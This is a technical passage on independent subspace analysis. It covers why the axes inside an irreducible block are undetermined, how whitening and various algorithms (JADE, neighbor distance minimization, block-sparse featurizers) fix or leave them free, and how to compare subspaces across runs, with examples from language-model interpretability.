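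Lahat and Jutten, in *Joint Blind Source Separation of Multidimensional Components*, call the contribution "better defined" than the source vector. They analyse several data sets at once, each with a different mixing matrix, and use the dependence between matching blocks across the data sets. Each block in each data set is still determined only up to its own arbitrary invertible matrix, so they measure their algorithm's error on the contributions, which don't require aligning the bases first.

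The individual sources inside a block may not exist as separate physical things. Lahat mentions a model of the heart as a single electric dipole rotating in space, which explains why heart recordings contain a multidimensional component. The dipole has a definite direction and strength at each moment, but its coordinates depend on the analyst's choice of axes, so three coordinates would not mean that the heart contains three sources.

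### A column does not determine its coordinate

When d is at least 2, every nonzero vector in the subspace is a column of some solution, because any such vector can be extended to a basis. Knowing one column therefore gives no information except that it lies in the subspace. Similarly, every nonzero combination of the rows of Wₘ is a row of some solution.

Nor does a column determine the coordinate that goes with it. Suppose the columns of a two-dimensional block are a₁ and a₂, with coordinates s₁ and s₂. The analyst keeps a₁ and replaces a₂ with a₁ + a₂. Then

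a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ = a₁(s₁ − s₂) + (a₁ + a₂)s₂.

Changing only the second column has changed only the first column's coordinate, from s₁ to s₁ − s₂. This is a shear, one of the changes of basis that Theis lists for a two-dimensional block, along with rotation. Naming a direction therefore doesn't determine how strongly it is present in an observation, because that also depends on the other axes.

### What whitening adds

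Whitening removes part of the freedom to choose a basis within a subspace. If the coordinates of a block have covariance C, a change of basis Bₘ turns C into BₘCBₘᵀ. Choosing Bₘ = C^(−1/2) makes the covariance the identity, so every block has white coordinates in some basis. After that, only orthogonal changes of basis keep the coordinates white, since the new covariance is BₘBₘᵀ and must equal I.

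An invertible d × d matrix has d² free numbers. The condition BₘBₘᵀ = I equates two symmetric matrices, which amounts to d(d + 1)/2 separate equations and leaves

d² − d(d + 1)/2 = d(d − 1)/2

free numbers. For a ten-dimensional block, whitening reduces 100 free numbers to 45. In the experiment with fifty letters, the whitened mixing matrix had 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 free numbers. Independence between the letters determined all but fifty of them, one angle for each letter.

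Requiring white coordinates removes d(d + 1)/2 free parameters from the change of basis by convention. Any block can be made white, so the requirement excludes no subspace and favours no direction inside one. It only sets the unit of measurement, so that a coordinate of 1 means one standard deviation. The columns of Aₘ then contain the original scale, because the covariance of the block's contribution is AₘAₘᵀ, which is the same for every choice of white coordinates.

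The same freedom exists when an analyst whitens a whole data set. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that the matrices that whiten data with covariance Σ are exactly those of the form QΣ^(−1/2), where Q is any orthogonal matrix. They all rescale the data by the same factors and differ only in the final rotation. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) also points out that infinitely many whitening matrices fit the same covariance.

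Kessy and colleagues compare five common whitening methods and find that each chooses Q by a different criterion. ZCA whitening sets Q = I, which keeps the whitened variables as close as possible to the original ones. PCA whitening concentrates as much of the original variation as possible in the first few coordinates. Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix.

Whitening turned the parallelogram from the first section into a tilted square, and the tilt depends on the whitening method. The axis of the second source lies 11 degrees clockwise from the horizontal with ZCA, 41 degrees clockwise with PCA, and 27 degrees anticlockwise with Cholesky. The covariance is the identity matrix in all three cases. ICA can correct the tilt because the coordinates are independent only when the axes are parallel to the edges of the square. Inside an irreducible block, no pair of axes has independent coordinates,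 so ICA cannot correct the tilt.

After whitening, a direction within a block determines its coordinate. Let e be a unit vector in the block's white coordinates. If the analyst keeps e as one axis, the other axes must be perpendicular to it, which rules out the shear above. The coordinate along e is then eᵀSᵐ however the other axes are turned. This benefit comes from the whitening convention, and the analyst still has no reason to prefer e to another unit vector.

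The convention is harmless when we know the exact covariance. In practice we estimate the covariance from a finite sample, so the true mixing matrix of the whitened data is not quite orthogonal. Lahat warns that a later rotation cannot correct this error, which puts methods that whiten first at a disadvantage compared with the best methods that do not.

### A rotation that is not a rotation in the original space

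Because the remaining freedom is orthogonal, changing the basis inside a subspace amounts to turning a rigid pair of perpendicular axes in whitened coordinates, but usually not in the original measurement coordinates.

Suppose a block's contribution has two coordinates (u₁, u₂) in the original space, with covariance diag(4, 1). Its standard deviations are 2 and 1, so the white coordinates are z₁ = u₁/2 and z₂ = u₂. Turning the white axes by 45 degrees gives the unit vectors

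e = (1, 1)/√2 and f = (−1, 1)/√2.

To find the directions that these represent in the original space, we double the first entry of each:

a = (2, 1)/√2 and b = (−2, 1)/√2.

These are the new columns of the mixing matrix. Their inner product is (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5, and each has squared length 2.5, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1.5/2.5 = −0.6, which is an angle of about 127 degrees.

The rows of the demixing matrix transform by the inverse of the change of basis. The coordinate along e is (z₁ + z₂)/√2 = (u₁/2 + u₂)/√2, so its row is (1/2, 1)/√2. The row for f is (−1/2, 1)/√2. The inner product of the rows is (−1/4 + 1)/2 = 0.375, and each has squared length 0.625, so their cosine is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6 and they are about 53 degrees apart.

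The two angles add up to 180 degrees because WₘAₘ = I requires each row to be perpendicular to the other column. A row and its own column also point in different directions, since the first column is proportional to (2, 1) and the first row to (1, 2). The coordinate appears in the data along its column, and an analyst uses its row to measure it.

Before the turn, the columns were (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. If the axes turn by an angle θ, the inner product of the columns is −3 sin θ cos θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. Requiring perpendicular columns in the original space therefore recovers the principal axes of the block, apart from order and sign. But this criterion is based on variance and depends on the units of measurement. If we measure u₁ in units twice as large, the covariance becomes the identity, and a and b become perpendicular.

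We can also do the reverse and turn the original axes by 45 degrees, which gives the coordinates (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (−u₁ + u₂)/√2. Each has variance 2.5, and their covariance is −1.5, so their correlation is −0.6. These coordinates are still a correct solution for the block if any invertible Bₘ is allowed, but not if we require white coordinates.

Turning the white axes can also change how many of an observation's coordinates are zero, and so how sparse it looks. The observation u = (2, 1) has white coordinates (1, 1) before the turn and (√2, 0) after it, so both directions seem equally active in the first basis but only one is active in the second. The squared length of the coordinate vector is 2 in both bases.

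This length is a property of the contribution, and we can calculate it without choosing a basis:

|Sᵐ|² = (Xᵐ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ Xᵐ,

where Σ is the covariance of the whole observation. For white sources Σ⁻¹ = WᵀW, and W turns Xᵐ into a vector that contains Sᵐ in the places of block m and zeros elsewhere. The same formula, applied to the difference between two contributions, gives their whitened distance.

### Seven points on a circle

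People often describe a coordinate by its top-activating examples, the observations for which its value is largest. Changing the basis can change which observations these are, as a small case shows.

Suppose a block takes seven equally likely values, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Number the points from 0 to 6 and place point k at the angle 360k/7 degrees:

pₖ = (cos(360k/7), sin(360k/7)).

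The mean is zero and the covariance matrix is half the identity. The variance is therefore the same in every direction, so PCA cannot select any axes. Whitening only enlarges the circle by a factor of √2, so a rotation in whitened coordinates is also a rotation in the original ones.

The block is irreducible. If its two coordinates were independent in some basis, the seven points would be all the combinations of m values of the first with n values of the second, so mn would equal seven. Since seven is prime, one coordinate would be constant and the points would lie on a line, which they do not.

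With the first axis through point 0, the first coordinate is 1 at point 0, 0.62 at its neighbours, points 1 and 6, −0.22 at points 2 and 5, and −0.90 at points 3 and 4. If the axes are turned by 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4, the first coordinate becomes 1 at point 1 and 0.62 at points 0 and 2. An analyst who named the coordinate after point 0 would now name it after point 1.

The new coordinate takes the same seven values with the same probabilities as the old one. Its variance, histogram and kurtosis are therefore the same, so the analyst cannot use them to decide which name is right. The two bases differ only in which value they assign to each point.

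If the axes turn by half as much, points 0 and 1 tie for the largest value, at 0.90. As the first axis goes once around the circle, each of the seven points is the top-activating example over an arc of 51.4 degrees. So a clear set of top-activating examples is not evidence that an analyst has found the right axis. The distances between the points are the same in every white basis, and so is their order around the circle, except that a reflection reverses its direction.

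The block also shows how dependence behaves when the axes turn. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, split the dependence between blocks into two terms:

dependence between blocks = dependence among all coordinates − total dependence within the blocks.

All three quantities are mutual informations. Suppose the other block is a single independent coordinate, so the left side is zero. When the first axis passes through one of the points, the mutual information within the seven-point block is 1.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At most other angles it is ln 7, or 1.95 nats. The dependence among all coordinates rises by the same amount, so the difference between the two stays zero.

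### Undetermined axes and symmetric distributions

Independence between blocks does not determine the axes inside a block. This is true of every irreducible block with two or more dimensions, whatever its distribution, because it follows from the algebra of Aₘ and Sᵐ alone. The seven points help to separate this claim from the claim that no axis inside the block is special, which is about the shape of the distribution and is often false.

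It is also true of a uniform ring, where the block is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, as it is of the disc. It is true of the spherical sources that Szabó and Lőrincz used to test their algorithm, too. They multiplied a direction, drawn uniformly from a sphere, by an independent random length. The length was uniform, exponential or lognormal, which gave three sources without a preferred direction.

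The seven points single out seven directions, each running from the centre to a point. Turning the points by 20 degrees moves them to places where there were none before, and the change would be visible in a plot. But ISA cannot use this difference to choose the axes, just as it could not turn the letters upright.

In white coordinates, let G be the set of orthogonal matrices B for which BSᵐ has the same distribution as Sᵐ. G describes the symmetry of the block.

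- For the ring, G contains every orthogonal matrix.
- For the seven points, G has 14 members: seven rotations, by multiples of 51.4 degrees, and seven reflections.
- For a source in the shape of the letter F, G contains only the identity.

The ambiguity of ISA is the full set of orthogonal matrices in all three cases. The axes are as undetermined for the letter F as they are for the ring, but only the ring has no distinguished directions to find. For the seven points, the distribution identifies the directions as a set but not which one is first, because a rotation in G turns any of them into any other. An analyst would need other information to pick out the first, such as a label attached to each point.

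Theis and colleagues write that no basis inside a signal subspace can be chosen "without additional knowledge", which is correct for their model because it makes no assumption about the shape of the signal. That knowledge can come from the data if the distribution inside the subspace distinguishes certain axes. Finding these axes requires a further criterion, such as sparsity or non-Gaussianity of the individual coordinates.

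A search for special axes can fail even when they exist. Kurtosis cannot distinguish the seven points from the uniform ring, because in both cases every coordinate with unit variance has an average fourth power of 1.5, whatever the angle. All averages of products of up to six coordinates also agree between the two. The first difference appears in the average seventh power, which is zero for the ring but about 0.18 for the seven points when the axis passes through a point.

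In other blocks the kurtosis does change with the axes. One example is the pair on a parabola from the previous section. With the second coordinate rescaled to unit variance, the pair is Z and (Z² − 1)/√2, where Z is Gaussian. The average fourth powers of these coordinates are 3 and 15. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both are 12. All these bases fit the ISA model equally well, even though their coordinates have very different distributions.

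Whether a subspace has special directions can also depend on whether the original units matter. A ring stretched into an ellipse with covariance diag(4, 1) has a long axis, but whitening turns it back into a ring. If there is a reason to compare lengths in the original units, the long axis is a real property of the data. The analyst can't recover it from the whitened coordinates alone, but can recover it from the covariance of the subspace's contribution.

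### Quantities that depend on the basis and quantities that do not

A change of basis inside a subspace does not alter anything we can calculate from the contribution Xᵐ alone. Removing the whole block from an observation has the same effect in every basis, because X − Xᵐ stays the same. The best linear classifier that uses all the block's coordinates also predicts a label equally well in every basis, because its weights can change to compensate and give the same predictions.

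The result of removing a single coordinate, or of predicting a label from it, depends on the basis chosen inside the subspace. In the example with covariance diag(4, 1), removing the first coordinate from the observation (2, 1) leaves (0, 1) in the original basis. If we rotate the whitened axes by 45 degrees, the first coordinate carries the subspace's entire contribution to this observation, so removing it leaves (0, 0).

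In the table below, "any change" means any invertible Bₘ, and "white axes turned" means an orthogonal Bₘ applied to white coordinates. "Changes" means that the quantity changes in general, though it may stay the same for a particular block or turn.

| Quantity | Any change | White axes turned |
|---|---|---|
| Span of Aₘ | same | same |
| Contribution AₘSᵐ and projector AₘWₘ | same | same |
| Distances between contributions in the original units | same | same |
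| Whitened norm and whitened distances, calculated with Σ⁻¹ | same | same |
| Dependence between blocks | same | same |
| Length of the coordinate vector as written | changes | same |
| Individual columns of Aₘ and rows of Wₘ | changes | changes |
| Values of a single coordinate | changes | changes |
| Sparsity and kurtosis of the coordinates | changes | changes |
| Dependence among the coordinates of one block | changes | changes |
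| Top-activating examples of a coordinate | changes | changes |

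## Which basis an algorithm returns, and how to compare two runs

An ISA algorithm returns a matrix with a column for each axis inside each block, even though independence between blocks does not determine those axes. If the algorithm's objective has different values for different bases of a block, the objective selects the axes. If it has the same value for all of them, the axes depend on the starting point and the details of the optimiser.

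### Objectives with and without a preferred basis

Suppose the data are white, and let J(W) be the objective for a demixing matrix W. The objective is rotation-invariant if J(BW) = J(W) for every orthogonal matrix B that rotates coordinates only within blocks. One example is the mutual information between blocks, which Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz use as the basic objective of ISA in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*.

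For a rotation-invariant objective, the gradient at BW is B times the gradient at W. If one run of plain gradient descent starts at W₀ and another at BW₀, every step of the second run is B times the matching step of the first. The runs end with the same subspaces, but their axes still differ by B, so the initialisation determines which basis each run returns.

Other objectives sum a score for each coordinate, such as its entropy or kurtosis. Rotating the axes inside a block changes these scores, and the algorithm returns the axes with the best total. Repeated runs can then agree on the axes, but a different score may lead to different axes.

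For example, in the pair on a parabola from earlier sections, the first coordinate has an excess kurtosis of 0 and the second has 12, the largest value in any direction. An algorithm that begins with the direction of largest kurtosis, as some versions of the ICA algorithm FastICA do, therefore returns these two axes.

JADE, another ICA algorithm, calculates a set of matrices from fourth-order cumulants and searches for the rotation that maximises the sum of their squared diagonal entries. If we turn the axes of the parabola by θ, this sum is 176 + 24 sin²2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. With enough data, each algorithm therefore gives the same axes in every run, but the two algorithms' axes differ by 45 degrees.

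A coordinate score cannot select axes if it has the same value in every direction. Every such score does for the disc, and kurtosis does for the seven points on a circle. In a finite sample, chance irregularities still make one angle score slightly better than the rest, so runs on the same sample may agree. To check whether the axes depend on the sample, an analyst has to repeat the analysis on new data as well as from a new starting point.

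### Energy and joint block diagonalisation

Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied ISA to natural images in 2000. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as pooling the outputs of a group of image filters into an energy, the sum of the squared outputs. The energy is the squared length of the block's coordinate vector, so a rotation inside the block does not change it.

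Suppose two idealised filters have profiles cos(kx) and sin(kx). Rotating the axes by θ gives cos(kx − θ) and sin(kx − θ), which also differ by a quarter of a cycle and produce the same energy. The objective can therefore determine the plane that the two filters span, but not their individual phases.

Joint block diagonalisation uses several symmetric matrices M₁, …, M_K calculated from the data. If the blocks are independent, these matrices are all block diagonal in the right coordinates. The algorithm searches for an orthogonal matrix E that minimises the sum of squares of the entries outside the blocks in all the matrices EᵀMₖE. A rotation within the blocks leaves this sum unchanged, so the objective does not determine the axes either.

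### Neighbor distance minimization

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, developed neighbor distance minimization (NDM) for neural network activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at one of its layers. NDM learns an orthogonal matrix R and a list of block sizes in six steps:

1. Set R to the identity matrix and divide the coordinates into small blocks of equal size. For language models, Huang and Hahn use 32 coordinates per block.
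2. Multiply a batch of activations by R and cut the results into blocks.
3. For each activation and each block, find the nearest neighbour in a pool of other activations, using only that block's coordinates. The largest pools contained about 410,000 activations.
4. Adjust R to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, keeping it orthogonal.
5. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between every two blocks and divide it by their combined dimension. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, then continue training.
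6. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

The distance to the nearest neighbour roughly measures entropy, since points close together have low entropy. R does not change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropies of the blocks also lowers the dependence between them. Huang and Hahn call this a heuristic interpretation. The standard entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance, but NDM minimises the distance itself because adding the logarithm did not help in their preliminary experiments.

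Rotating all the points within a block changes neither the distances between them nor their nearest neighbours, so the NDM objective does not determine the axes within the block. But every run starts with R as the identity, so two runs may end with similar axes because they began with the same ones. To test whether the axes are stable, an analyst should start each run from a different random orthogonal matrix.

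Merging can also influence the basis. One of Huang and Hahn's runs on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, produced a 128-dimensional block, the size of four initial 32-dimensional blocks. Merging does not change the weights of R, except perhaps their order, so groups of 32 coordinates in the large block may still reflect the earlier division. The final objective does not favor these groups over any other way of dividing the block.

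In experiments with toy models, Huang and Hahn regularly mixed the rows of two blocks with a random orthogonal matrix, because R tended to get stuck in poor solutions. The final axes in those experiments therefore depend on random numbers as well.

### Block-sparse featurizers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rewrite network activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. The block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) of Fel and colleagues have small subspaces as dictionary entries instead. A BSF with G blocks of b coordinates approximates an activation x, written as a row vector, by

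x̂ = zD = z₁D₁ + … + z_G D_G.

Here z_g contains the coordinates of block g, and the b rows of D_g span its subspace. Only a few blocks are active, meaning they have a nonzero z_g.

For any orthogonal matrix Q,

z_g D_g = (z_g Qᵀ)(Q D_g),

which is the change of basis from earlier sections, written for row vectors. Fel and colleagues argue that a penalty on the code should have the same value in every rotated basis if it is to describe the feature itself. Any two coordinate vectors of equal length are rotations of each other, so a penalty on a single block can then depend only on the norm ‖z_g‖.

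They also derive such a penalty from a statistical model. In this model, each block is active with probability π, and its coordinates are then uniform in a ball. The activation also contains Gaussian noise of variance σ². The most probable code minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ · (number of active blocks),

where λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π) and V is the volume of the ball. The derivation assumes from the start that no direction inside the block is special, because a ball is round. It justifies choosing blocks by their norms under that assumption, but is not evidence that real features satisfy it.

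Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations:

- The Vanilla BSF calculates the coordinates with a linear encoder, keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. The encoder and the dictionary D are learned separately.
- The Grassmannian BSF requires the rows of each D_g to be perpendicular unit vectors. It has no separate encoder and calculates z_g = γxD_gᵀ, where γ is a single learned number, before selecting blocks in the same way.
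- The Group Lasso BSF uses a linear encoder and multiplies each z_g by max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0), where θ is a learned threshold. Short vectors become zero and longer ones shrink. The training loss also includes a penalty on the sum of the norms.

None of the three uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is common in SAEs. A ReLU would confine a two-dimensional block to one quadrant of its plane, and the axes would determine which quadrant.

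The objective does not determine the axes of a BSF, but the training procedure can still rotate them for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. Fel and colleagues train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so rotating the starting weights does not simply rotate the result. In the Grassmannian BSF, they also use a QR decomposition every 20 steps to make the vectors orthonormal again. This keeps the first direction and makes each later one perpendicular to those before it, so the result depends on the order of the rows.

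Fel and colleagues therefore do not interpret the learned axes. They apply PCA to each block's contributions and use the resulting axes, ordered by variance. These axes are repeatable up to sign, unless the variances are equal, as they are for a uniform circle.

### Objectives that score single coordinates

An ordinary SAE limits the number of active latents or penalises the sum of their absolute values. Both depend on the axes, since a rotation can change how many coordinates are zero.

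If a feature forms a circle, two latents along perpendicular axes that can take positive and negative values would reproduce every point, but both would be active almost everywhere. Fel and colleagues explain that a tight limit on active latents favours many directions, each covering a small region of the circle. With eight evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, the SAE loses only 5% of the squared length on average. Rotating all eight by the same angle gives the same loss on a uniform circle, so part of the choice still comes from the initialisation or the sample.

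ICA followed by grouping also selects axes by a coordinate score. Its first step minimises the total entropy of the single coordinates, and its second sorts these coordinates into blocks according to the dependence that remains between them. Since sorting does not turn the axes, the final basis is the one that ICA found. Szabó and colleagues prove that the method can find the correct blocks if the coordinates uᵢ of every true block satisfy

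H(Σ wᵢuᵢ) ≥ Σ wᵢ²H(uᵢ)

for all weights with Σ wᵢ² = 1. Spherical blocks satisfy this with equality, because their entropy is the same in every direction. ICA can then separate the block from the others, but has no reason to choose one basis inside it.

Theis takes a similar approach to joint block diagonalisation. His algorithm, SJADE, makes the matrices as diagonal as possible, as JADE does, and then reorders the coordinates. He proves that an exact block diagonalisation is a local optimum of JADE's criterion if every block is also as diagonal as possible.

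In each matrix, the entry linking two coordinates from different blocks is zero. If a and b are the diagonal entries for these coordinates, rotating the pair by θ lowers the sum of squared diagonal entries by 2 sin²θ cos²θ (a − b)², so mixing the blocks in this way never improves the criterion. Within a block, the linking entries need not be zero, and optimising the criterion gives the axes that make them small. SJADE therefore returns JADE's axes, whereas an algorithm that minimised only the entries outside the blocks would leave the axes within each block undetermined. Theis notes that the criterion may also have other optima, which need not be block diagonal.

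### The simulations of Theis

In one experiment, Theis applied three ICA algorithms, FastICA, JADE and Extended Infomax, to mixtures of a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional irreducible source. None recovered the original mixing matrix in any of 100 runs, but JADE and Extended Infomax did find the two subspaces. The error measure alone would not have shown this, because it compared single columns, so a perfect score required the original axes of the two-dimensional source. Theis's result on diagonalisation explains why JADE found the subspaces, but it does not cover Extended Infomax, because that algorithm does not diagonalise cumulant matrices.

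A second experiment tested the block diagonalisation separately. Theis generated 100 random symmetric matrices of size 40 × 40 with blocks of sizes 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. He applied the same random rotation to all of them and added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, so the signal had about three times the power of the noise. The algorithm recovered all the block sizes, and its matrix E was correct up to transformations within blocks and the order of blocks of equal size. The method therefore tolerates considerable noise in the matrices, but the experiment did not test how many observations are needed to estimate such matrices from data.

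He then tested SJADE on 10,000 samples from a ten-dimensional mixture with blocks of sizes 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. It split one two-dimensional source into two single coordinates, so it returned blocks of sizes 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Combining the two coordinates recovered the original source. Theis found the method quite sensitive to the choice of threshold. In another test, with two Gaussian coordinates among five, recovery was nearly perfect in 99 of 100 runs and failed in one.

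### Measuring the distance between subspaces

To compare two runs, an analyst first needs to express both in the same coordinates. For ISA on white data, this means using the same whitening matrix. NDM and the Grassmannian BSF use perpendicular axes in the original activation space, so the analyst can compare their subspaces there.

Let the columns of U₁ and U₂ be orthonormal bases of two subspaces of dimension d. The singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁, …, θ_d between the subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used in their own subspace.

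The orthogonal projectors of the two subspaces are P₁ = U₁U₁ᵀ and P₂ = U₂U₂ᵀ. The sum of the squared entries of their difference is

‖P₁ − P₂‖² = 2(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_d).

We call ‖P₁ − P₂‖ the projector distance. It is zero only if the subspaces are the same, and neither the distance nor the angles change if we rotate the basis of either subspace.

The analyst computes this distance for every pair of same-size blocks from the two runs and chooses the one-to-one matching with the smallest total. If the block sizes differ, the principal angles can show whether one run has split a block of the other, because all the angles between a subspace and a larger one that contains it are zero. In Theis's ten-dimensional test, SJADE split one source into two single coordinates, and each should lie almost entirely within that source's plane.

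Large subspaces overlap considerably by chance. If we measure overlap as the average of cos²θ over the d angles, two random d-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space have an expected overlap of d/n. For two 128-dimensional blocks in GPT-2 Small, that is 128/768, or about 0.17.

### A block version of the Amari index

The Amari index summarises a whole decomposition in one number. Szabó and colleagues use a normalised version to measure the quality of their solutions. To define a version for blocks, let W₁ be the demixing matrix of one run and A₂ the mixing matrix of the other, and cut G = W₁A₂ into submatrices Gᵢⱼ that match the blocks. Let gᵢⱼ be the square root of the sum of squared entries of Gᵢⱼ. For M blocks, the index is

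r = [Σᵢ (Σⱼ gᵢⱼ / maxⱼ gᵢⱼ − 1) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ gᵢⱼ / maxᵢ gᵢⱼ − 1)] / (2M(M − 1)).

The index is 0 if each block of one run corresponds to exactly one block of the other, and 1 if all the gᵢⱼ are equal. Rotations within blocks do not affect it in white coordinates. It becomes an index for ordinary ICA when all blocks have size one.

An average over many blocks can hide a serious error. Suppose two runs agree on 48 of 50 equally large blocks, but one run mixes the remaining two in equal parts. The four affected terms each contribute 1, so the index is 4/4,900, or less than 0.1%. Reporting the principal angles for each matched pair as well is therefore safer.

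The index also requires the blocks to form an invertible mixing matrix. The BSFs that Fel and colleagues trained had at least 4,096 blocks for 768-dimensional activations, so their subspaces overlap and the index does not apply, though principal angles can still be used.

### Two runs with axes 45 degrees apart

Take the disc and the line from the first section in white coordinates, with e₁, e₂ and e₃ as unit vectors along the coordinate axes. Run A finds the correct plane, with axes e₁ and e₂, and the correct line, e₃. Run B finds the same plane and line, but its axes in the plane are

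(e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (−e₁ + e₂)/√2.

The projectors for runs A and B both keep the first two coordinates of a vector and set the third to zero, so the projector distance is zero. But each axis of run B has a cosine of only 0.71, ignoring the sign, with either axis of run A. An analyst who matches single axes might therefore conclude that the result is unstable.

Now suppose run C tilts the plane, so its axes are (e₁ + e₃)/√2 and e₂. Suppose also that run D swaps e₁ and e₃, so its plane contains e₂ and e₃ and its line is e₁. The table compares all three runs with run A.

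| Run | Average best-matched cosine in the plane | Principal angles | Projector distance | Block Amari index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.71 | 0°, 0° | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.85 | 0°, 45° | 1 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.50 | 0°, 90° | 1.41 | 0.50 |

Run C agrees with run A better than run B does when judged by cosines, even though run C has the wrong plane. The block Amari index correctly gives zero only to run B, but it ranks run D above run C, even though run D's plane is further from the correct one. Intermediate values of the index are therefore hard to interpret when the blocks have unequal sizes.

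The error in the cosines grows with the dimension of the subspace. If two runs find the same 128-dimensional subspace but unrelated axes within it, the best cosine for a given axis is typically only about 0.25.

### Aligning the axes

An analyst sometimes needs to compare coordinates, for example to transfer labels from one run to another. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment rotates one basis to match the other as closely as possible. Let Y₁ and Y₂ contain the white coordinates of the same N observations in two matched blocks, with one column per observation. The method finds the orthogonal matrix B that minimises ‖Y₁ − BY₂‖². If the singular value decomposition of Y₁Y₂ᵀ is LΣRᵀ, the solution is B = LRᵀ.

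The average squared difference that remains for each observation is

2[(1 − cos θ₁) + … + (1 − cos θ_d)],

which depends only on the principal angles. Good agreement after alignment therefore confirms that the runs found the same subspace, but says nothing about whether they found the same axes.

Two runs have the same axes if the matrix B only reorders the coordinates and changes their signs. For runs A and B, the matrix is a rotation of 45 degrees, so their axes differ. If the axes stay nearly the same over many runs with new samples and random starting points, something in the method or the data selects them. On the parabola, JADE would return nearly the same axes each time, but another ICA algorithm would return different ones.

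### Allowing too much rotation

The opposite error is to allow rotations across blocks. Any two white solutions for the same data differ by an orthogonal matrix, so a single Procrustes alignment of the whole space always makes them coincide. It would give a perfect score to runs B, C and D, and even to a random rotation of the white data, so each matched pair of blocks has to be aligned separately.

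Matching single axes while ignoring their blocks can also miss a mistake. Runs A and D contain the same three axes, so every axis has a perfect match, but run D puts e₁ and e₃ in the wrong blocks.

A rotation inside a block can be ignored only if the block is irreducible. If one run returns the two uniform sources of the square from the first section and another returns axes at 45 degrees to them, the projector distance between the runs is zero, even though the second run missed axes that are identifiable by Comon's theorem.

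## Testing whether a recovered subspace splits further

Some algorithms return blocks that contain several independent parts. NDM starts with 32 coordinates per block and then only merges blocks, and a block-sparse featurizer gives every block the same size. The axes inside a block with several independent parts may not be arbitrary, because by Comon's theorem the axes of independent, non-Gaussian coordinates are unique up to order and scale. An analyst therefore has to test whether a block splits further before calling its axes arbitrary.

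A block can also split into smaller blocks that are not all one-dimensional. If an algorithm returns the whole cylinder from the first section as one block, a good test will separate the line from the disc. This fixes the direction of the line but leaves the choice of axes within the disc arbitrary.

### Corners of a square and points on a circle

Suppose a block takes the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) with equal probability. Each coordinate is a random sign that carries no information about the other, so the block splits into two independent parts.

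Rotating the axes makes the coordinates dependent. At 45 degrees, the points lie at (√2, 0), (0, √2), (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2), and the mutual information between the coordinates is 1 bit. At any other angle between 0 and 90 degrees, all four points have different first coordinates, so the first coordinate determines the second and the mutual information is 2 bits. The mutual information is zero only for the original axes, up to order and sign.

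Seven points on a circle cannot split because seven is prime, as shown earlier. That argument does not cover twelve points, since 12 = 3 × 4, but a more general one covers both. If two independent coordinates take m and n values, every combination occurs, so the points form a grid with m columns of n points each. The points in a column lie on a line, and a line meets a circle in at most two points, so n is at most 2. Likewise, m is at most 2 because the points in a row lie on a line. The grid therefore has at most four points, so a block of five or more points on a circle cannot split. This holds in any basis, because an invertible linear map turns the circle into an ellipse, which a line also meets in at most two points.

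### Separable features and mixtures

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, developed a test of this kind for language models. They define a d-dimensional feature f as a function that assigns a vector of d numbers to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift turn f into a pair (a, b) that meets at least one of two conditions:

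- **Separable:** a and b are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- **Mixture:** the distribution consists of two parts that never occur together, and in one of them b is always zero.

Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of place names, if the two are independent. Their example of a mixture is dog breed, when each breed has its own coordinate and only one is active at a time. Neither feature is a single thing that needs several dimensions to describe.

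Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two indices that measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information that any rotation can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a thin band:

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]),

where the maximum is over all vectors v and numbers c. A low S suggests that the feature is separable, and a high M suggests that it is a mixture.

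In two dimensions, a single angle describes the rotation. Engels and colleagues centre the points, scale them so that the coordinates have an average variance of 1, and try 1,000 angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a 40 × 40 grid covering a 6 × 6 square and calculate the mutual information from the share of points in each cell.

The cells are 0.15 wide, which helps with discrete data. For the four corner points, the exact mutual information jumps from 0 to 2 bits as soon as the axes turn, but the estimate stays at zero for turns of up to almost 3 degrees because the points remain in the same cells. A sweep with small steps will therefore not miss the minimum.

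To find the fullest band, they adjust v and c by gradient descent for 10,000 steps. A point is either inside a band or outside it, which gives no useful gradient, so they start with a soft-edged band and gradually sharpen its edges. The search may miss the fullest band and therefore underestimate the index.

### The days of the week in GPT-2

Engels and colleagues started from an SAE with about 25,000 latents, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They grouped the latents into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions. For each cluster, they ran the SAE with all other latents set to zero, dropped the activations for which no latent in the cluster was active, and applied PCA to the remaining reconstructions.

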